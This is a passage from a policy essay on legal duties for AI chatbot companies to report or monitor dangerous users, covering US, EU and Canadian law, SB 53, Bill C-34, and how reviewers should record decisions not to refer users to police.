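Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, an online service that gains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The section states that services do not have to monitor their users or search for the material. A court can fine a service with at least 100 million monthly users up to $850,000 for a first knowing and willful failure to report, and up to $1 million for a later one. A companion section protects services from most liability for making reports.

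Companies have responded very differently. In 2023 Meta's services made about 30 million reports, while Apple made 267. Apple had announced a plan in 2021 to check photos that users uploaded to its cloud storage, but dropped it after privacy advocates objected. Apple may well have had good reasons for dropping the plan, and the law gave it no incentive to continue.

Even this kind of reporting harms innocent people. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos, and Google reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account, as The New York Times reported in 2022.

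A law requiring companies to report threats of violence would probably cause more mistakes than one for abuse material. Abuse material is illegal in itself, and software can match a file to a known image almost without error. A threat matters because of what the user may do later, and even careful reviewers would usually be wrong about that. The law would also give companies a reason to read fewer conversations, because reading one could create a duty to report it. But once a reviewer had read something alarming, reporting it would be the safe choice for the company, even if the reviewer thought the user was probably harmless.

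Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. It's unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, since the rule was written for companies that store what users post.

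### Requiring monitoring as well

If the law also required companies to search for dangerous users, they could no longer protect themselves by staying ignorant. A rational company would buy whatever scanning system the regulator accepted. It would then refer doubtful cases to the police, because it could face a penalty for failing to report a killer but probably not for reporting a harmless user, such as a novelist. In the earlier example of a classifier applied to a billion users, a company that referred every flagged user would give the police about 1,100 names for each person planning a killing.

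In the United States, a law ordering companies to search their users' conversations would also raise a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. A defense lawyer could argue that a company following the order was acting for the government and therefore needed a warrant. A judge who agreed might exclude the evidence, so the law could make it harder to convict the dangerous people it was meant to catch.

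Reporting to police could deter people from asking for help, and this cost is the hardest to measure. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards studied states that adopted rules like the one in *Tarasoff*, which can require therapists to warn a patient's potential victims. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5 percent, possibly because violent patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided taking them on. An effect this large is hard to believe, since few killers are in therapy, but the study is a reason not to assume that more reporting saves lives. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes warn Canada's government that prioritizing reporting would raise privacy and constitutional concerns while neglecting how companies design chatbots.

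A duty to report serious threats that staff have already found seems better than a duty to search for them, but only if the law also rewards companies for searching. Otherwise, the reporting duty would give companies another reason not to search.

### Whether AI safety laws cover a single death

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow, covering only deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from a loss of control over a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk," and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion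 in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve particular behavior by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

One user's suicide would therefore almost never count, and the Tumbler Ridge attack, which killed eight people and wounded 27, would not count either. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report but is likewise aimed at catastrophes.

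The EU's AI Act goes further, because its definition of a "serious incident" includes a single death that an AI system directly or indirectly led to. Providers of high-risk systems must report such a death within ten days of becoming aware of it, though an ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A suicide or shooting in Europe could fall under that rule if the company found that its model had probably contributed. These reports go to regulators after the harm, so they would not warn the police about a dangerous user. The duty also depends on what the company has learned, which again gives it a reason not to investigate a death too closely.

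### Canada's online safety bill

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available.

The bill does not require the company to call the police. Each chatbot operator would have to give a new regulator a safety plan describing the criteria and processes, "if any," that it uses to decide whether to notify police. The plan would also have to state how many notifications the company made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, but the public version would omit the circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34,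 the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says that the regulator would issue guidelines on when to notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and that services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content.

A chatbot can't interrupt users who express violent intentions unless software checks what they write. So in practice the bill requires a kind of monitoring, but a company could do all of it without any employee learning about a dangerous user.

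Niki Sharma, British Columbia's attorney general, called the bill promising but said it fell short of her government's request for a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats (Government of British Columbia, 2026).

The bill could still affect criminal cases, because it might create a duty to act that Canadian prosecutors would otherwise struggle to find. If it passes and a chatbot keeps helping a user who has said they plan to kill someone, prosecutors could argue that the company breached its duty to interrupt. They could also use the regulator's guidelines to show whether a careful company would have called the police.

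The safety plans would also be useful evidence, because they must include risk assessments and summaries of the company's research on harmful behavior by its chatbot. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) warns that published plans could become a roadmap for class actions. A company might respond by doing less research. The bill partly offsets this by offering a due diligence defense against its penalties, which gives companies a reason to keep researching harmful behavior. Those penalties can reach 3 percent of global revenue, or 5 percent after a criminal conviction.

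The House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). On December 5, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so a duty to report to the police is unlikely to be added to the bill without the minister's support.

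### The British Columbia and Florida proposals

In September Sharma said she had also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code, which provinces cannot change themselves. L'Écho de Laval's *Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that she wanted a clearer way to hold people and companies responsible for what AI does, and thought this would change how AI companies behave. She had not yet received a reply. Her public remarks did not make clear whether she wanted a new crime of failing to report or a broader rule attributing a chatbot's acts to its maker. If the crime of failing to report depended on what a company knew, companies would have a reason to monitor less, whereas the broader rule might apply whether or not they monitored.

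The same uncertainty affects the corporate penalties that Uthmeier proposed for Florida on September 8, because his office did not release full legislative language (The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026)). Besides shootings, his concerns include scams and harmful medical advice, according to FOX 13 News' *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026).

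If the final law required no knowledge, a company could not avoid liability by staying ignorant. But Arlen's original problem would remain, because a company that searched its logs for crimes would create evidence against itself. Florida could reduce that problem by adding a due diligence defense like Canada's, or much lower fines for companies that find and report their chatbots' failures.

### Recording a decision not to refer a user

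Until the law is clearer, companies will keep deciding for themselves whom to report. Suppose that a reviewer reads a conversation in which a man talks about killing his former manager, and the company closes his account without calling the police. The reviewer could write "Does not meet threshold, no referral." A more careful record would include:

- which messages the reviewer read, and which they did not
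- what the software had flagged, and how often such flags turn out to be right
- whether the reviewer thought the man meant it, and why
- which version of the referral rules applied
- who made the decision, who disagreed and what the answer to them was
- what the company did instead, and when someone would check whether he had come back

If the man later kills the manager, a jury reading the short note would have to guess what the reviewer thought. The longer note could show that the reviewer honestly believed the man was angry but unlikely to act, which is a good answer to a charge that requires knowledge. It could also help against a charge of recklessness by showing that the company took the risk seriously, weighed the harm of sending armed police to a man who was probably harmless, and stopped its chatbot from helping him.

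The same record could hurt the company. If the reviewer wrote that there was a one in twenty chance he meant it, the prosecutor has proof that someone was aware of a risk to life, and only has to persuade the jury that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. A colleague's written objection shows that the decision-maker heard the case for calling the police. If the company committed in the record to checking for a new account in two weeks and nobody did, the record also shows a standard of care that the company set and failed to meet.

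A company might therefore be tempted to control the words its reviewers use. A 2008 General Motors training presentation told employees to avoid words such as "deathtrap" and to write "issue" instead of "problem." When regulators published this advice during the ignition switch scandal, the company looked as if it had been hiding what it knew. Companies can reasonably ask reviewers to separate what they read from what they infer, but not to understate their concern.

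Evidence rules also favor the prosecution. A prosecutor can generally use a company's own records against it, but a company that offers its records in its own defense usually has to show that it made them in the ordinary course of business. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad wanted to use a statement that a train's engineer, who died before the trial, had given two days after a crossing accident. The Supreme Court excluded the statement because its main use was in litigation, not in running a railroad. A company would do better to make the same kind of record for its safety team in every serious case, as the case happens, than to have a lawyer write a memo once a user looks likely to cause trouble.

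Good records of individual decisions can also be more damaging to the company when read together than separately, as the doubts about 572 users were in the earlier example. A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone senior had considered the records together, and whether the company had changed its rules afterwards.
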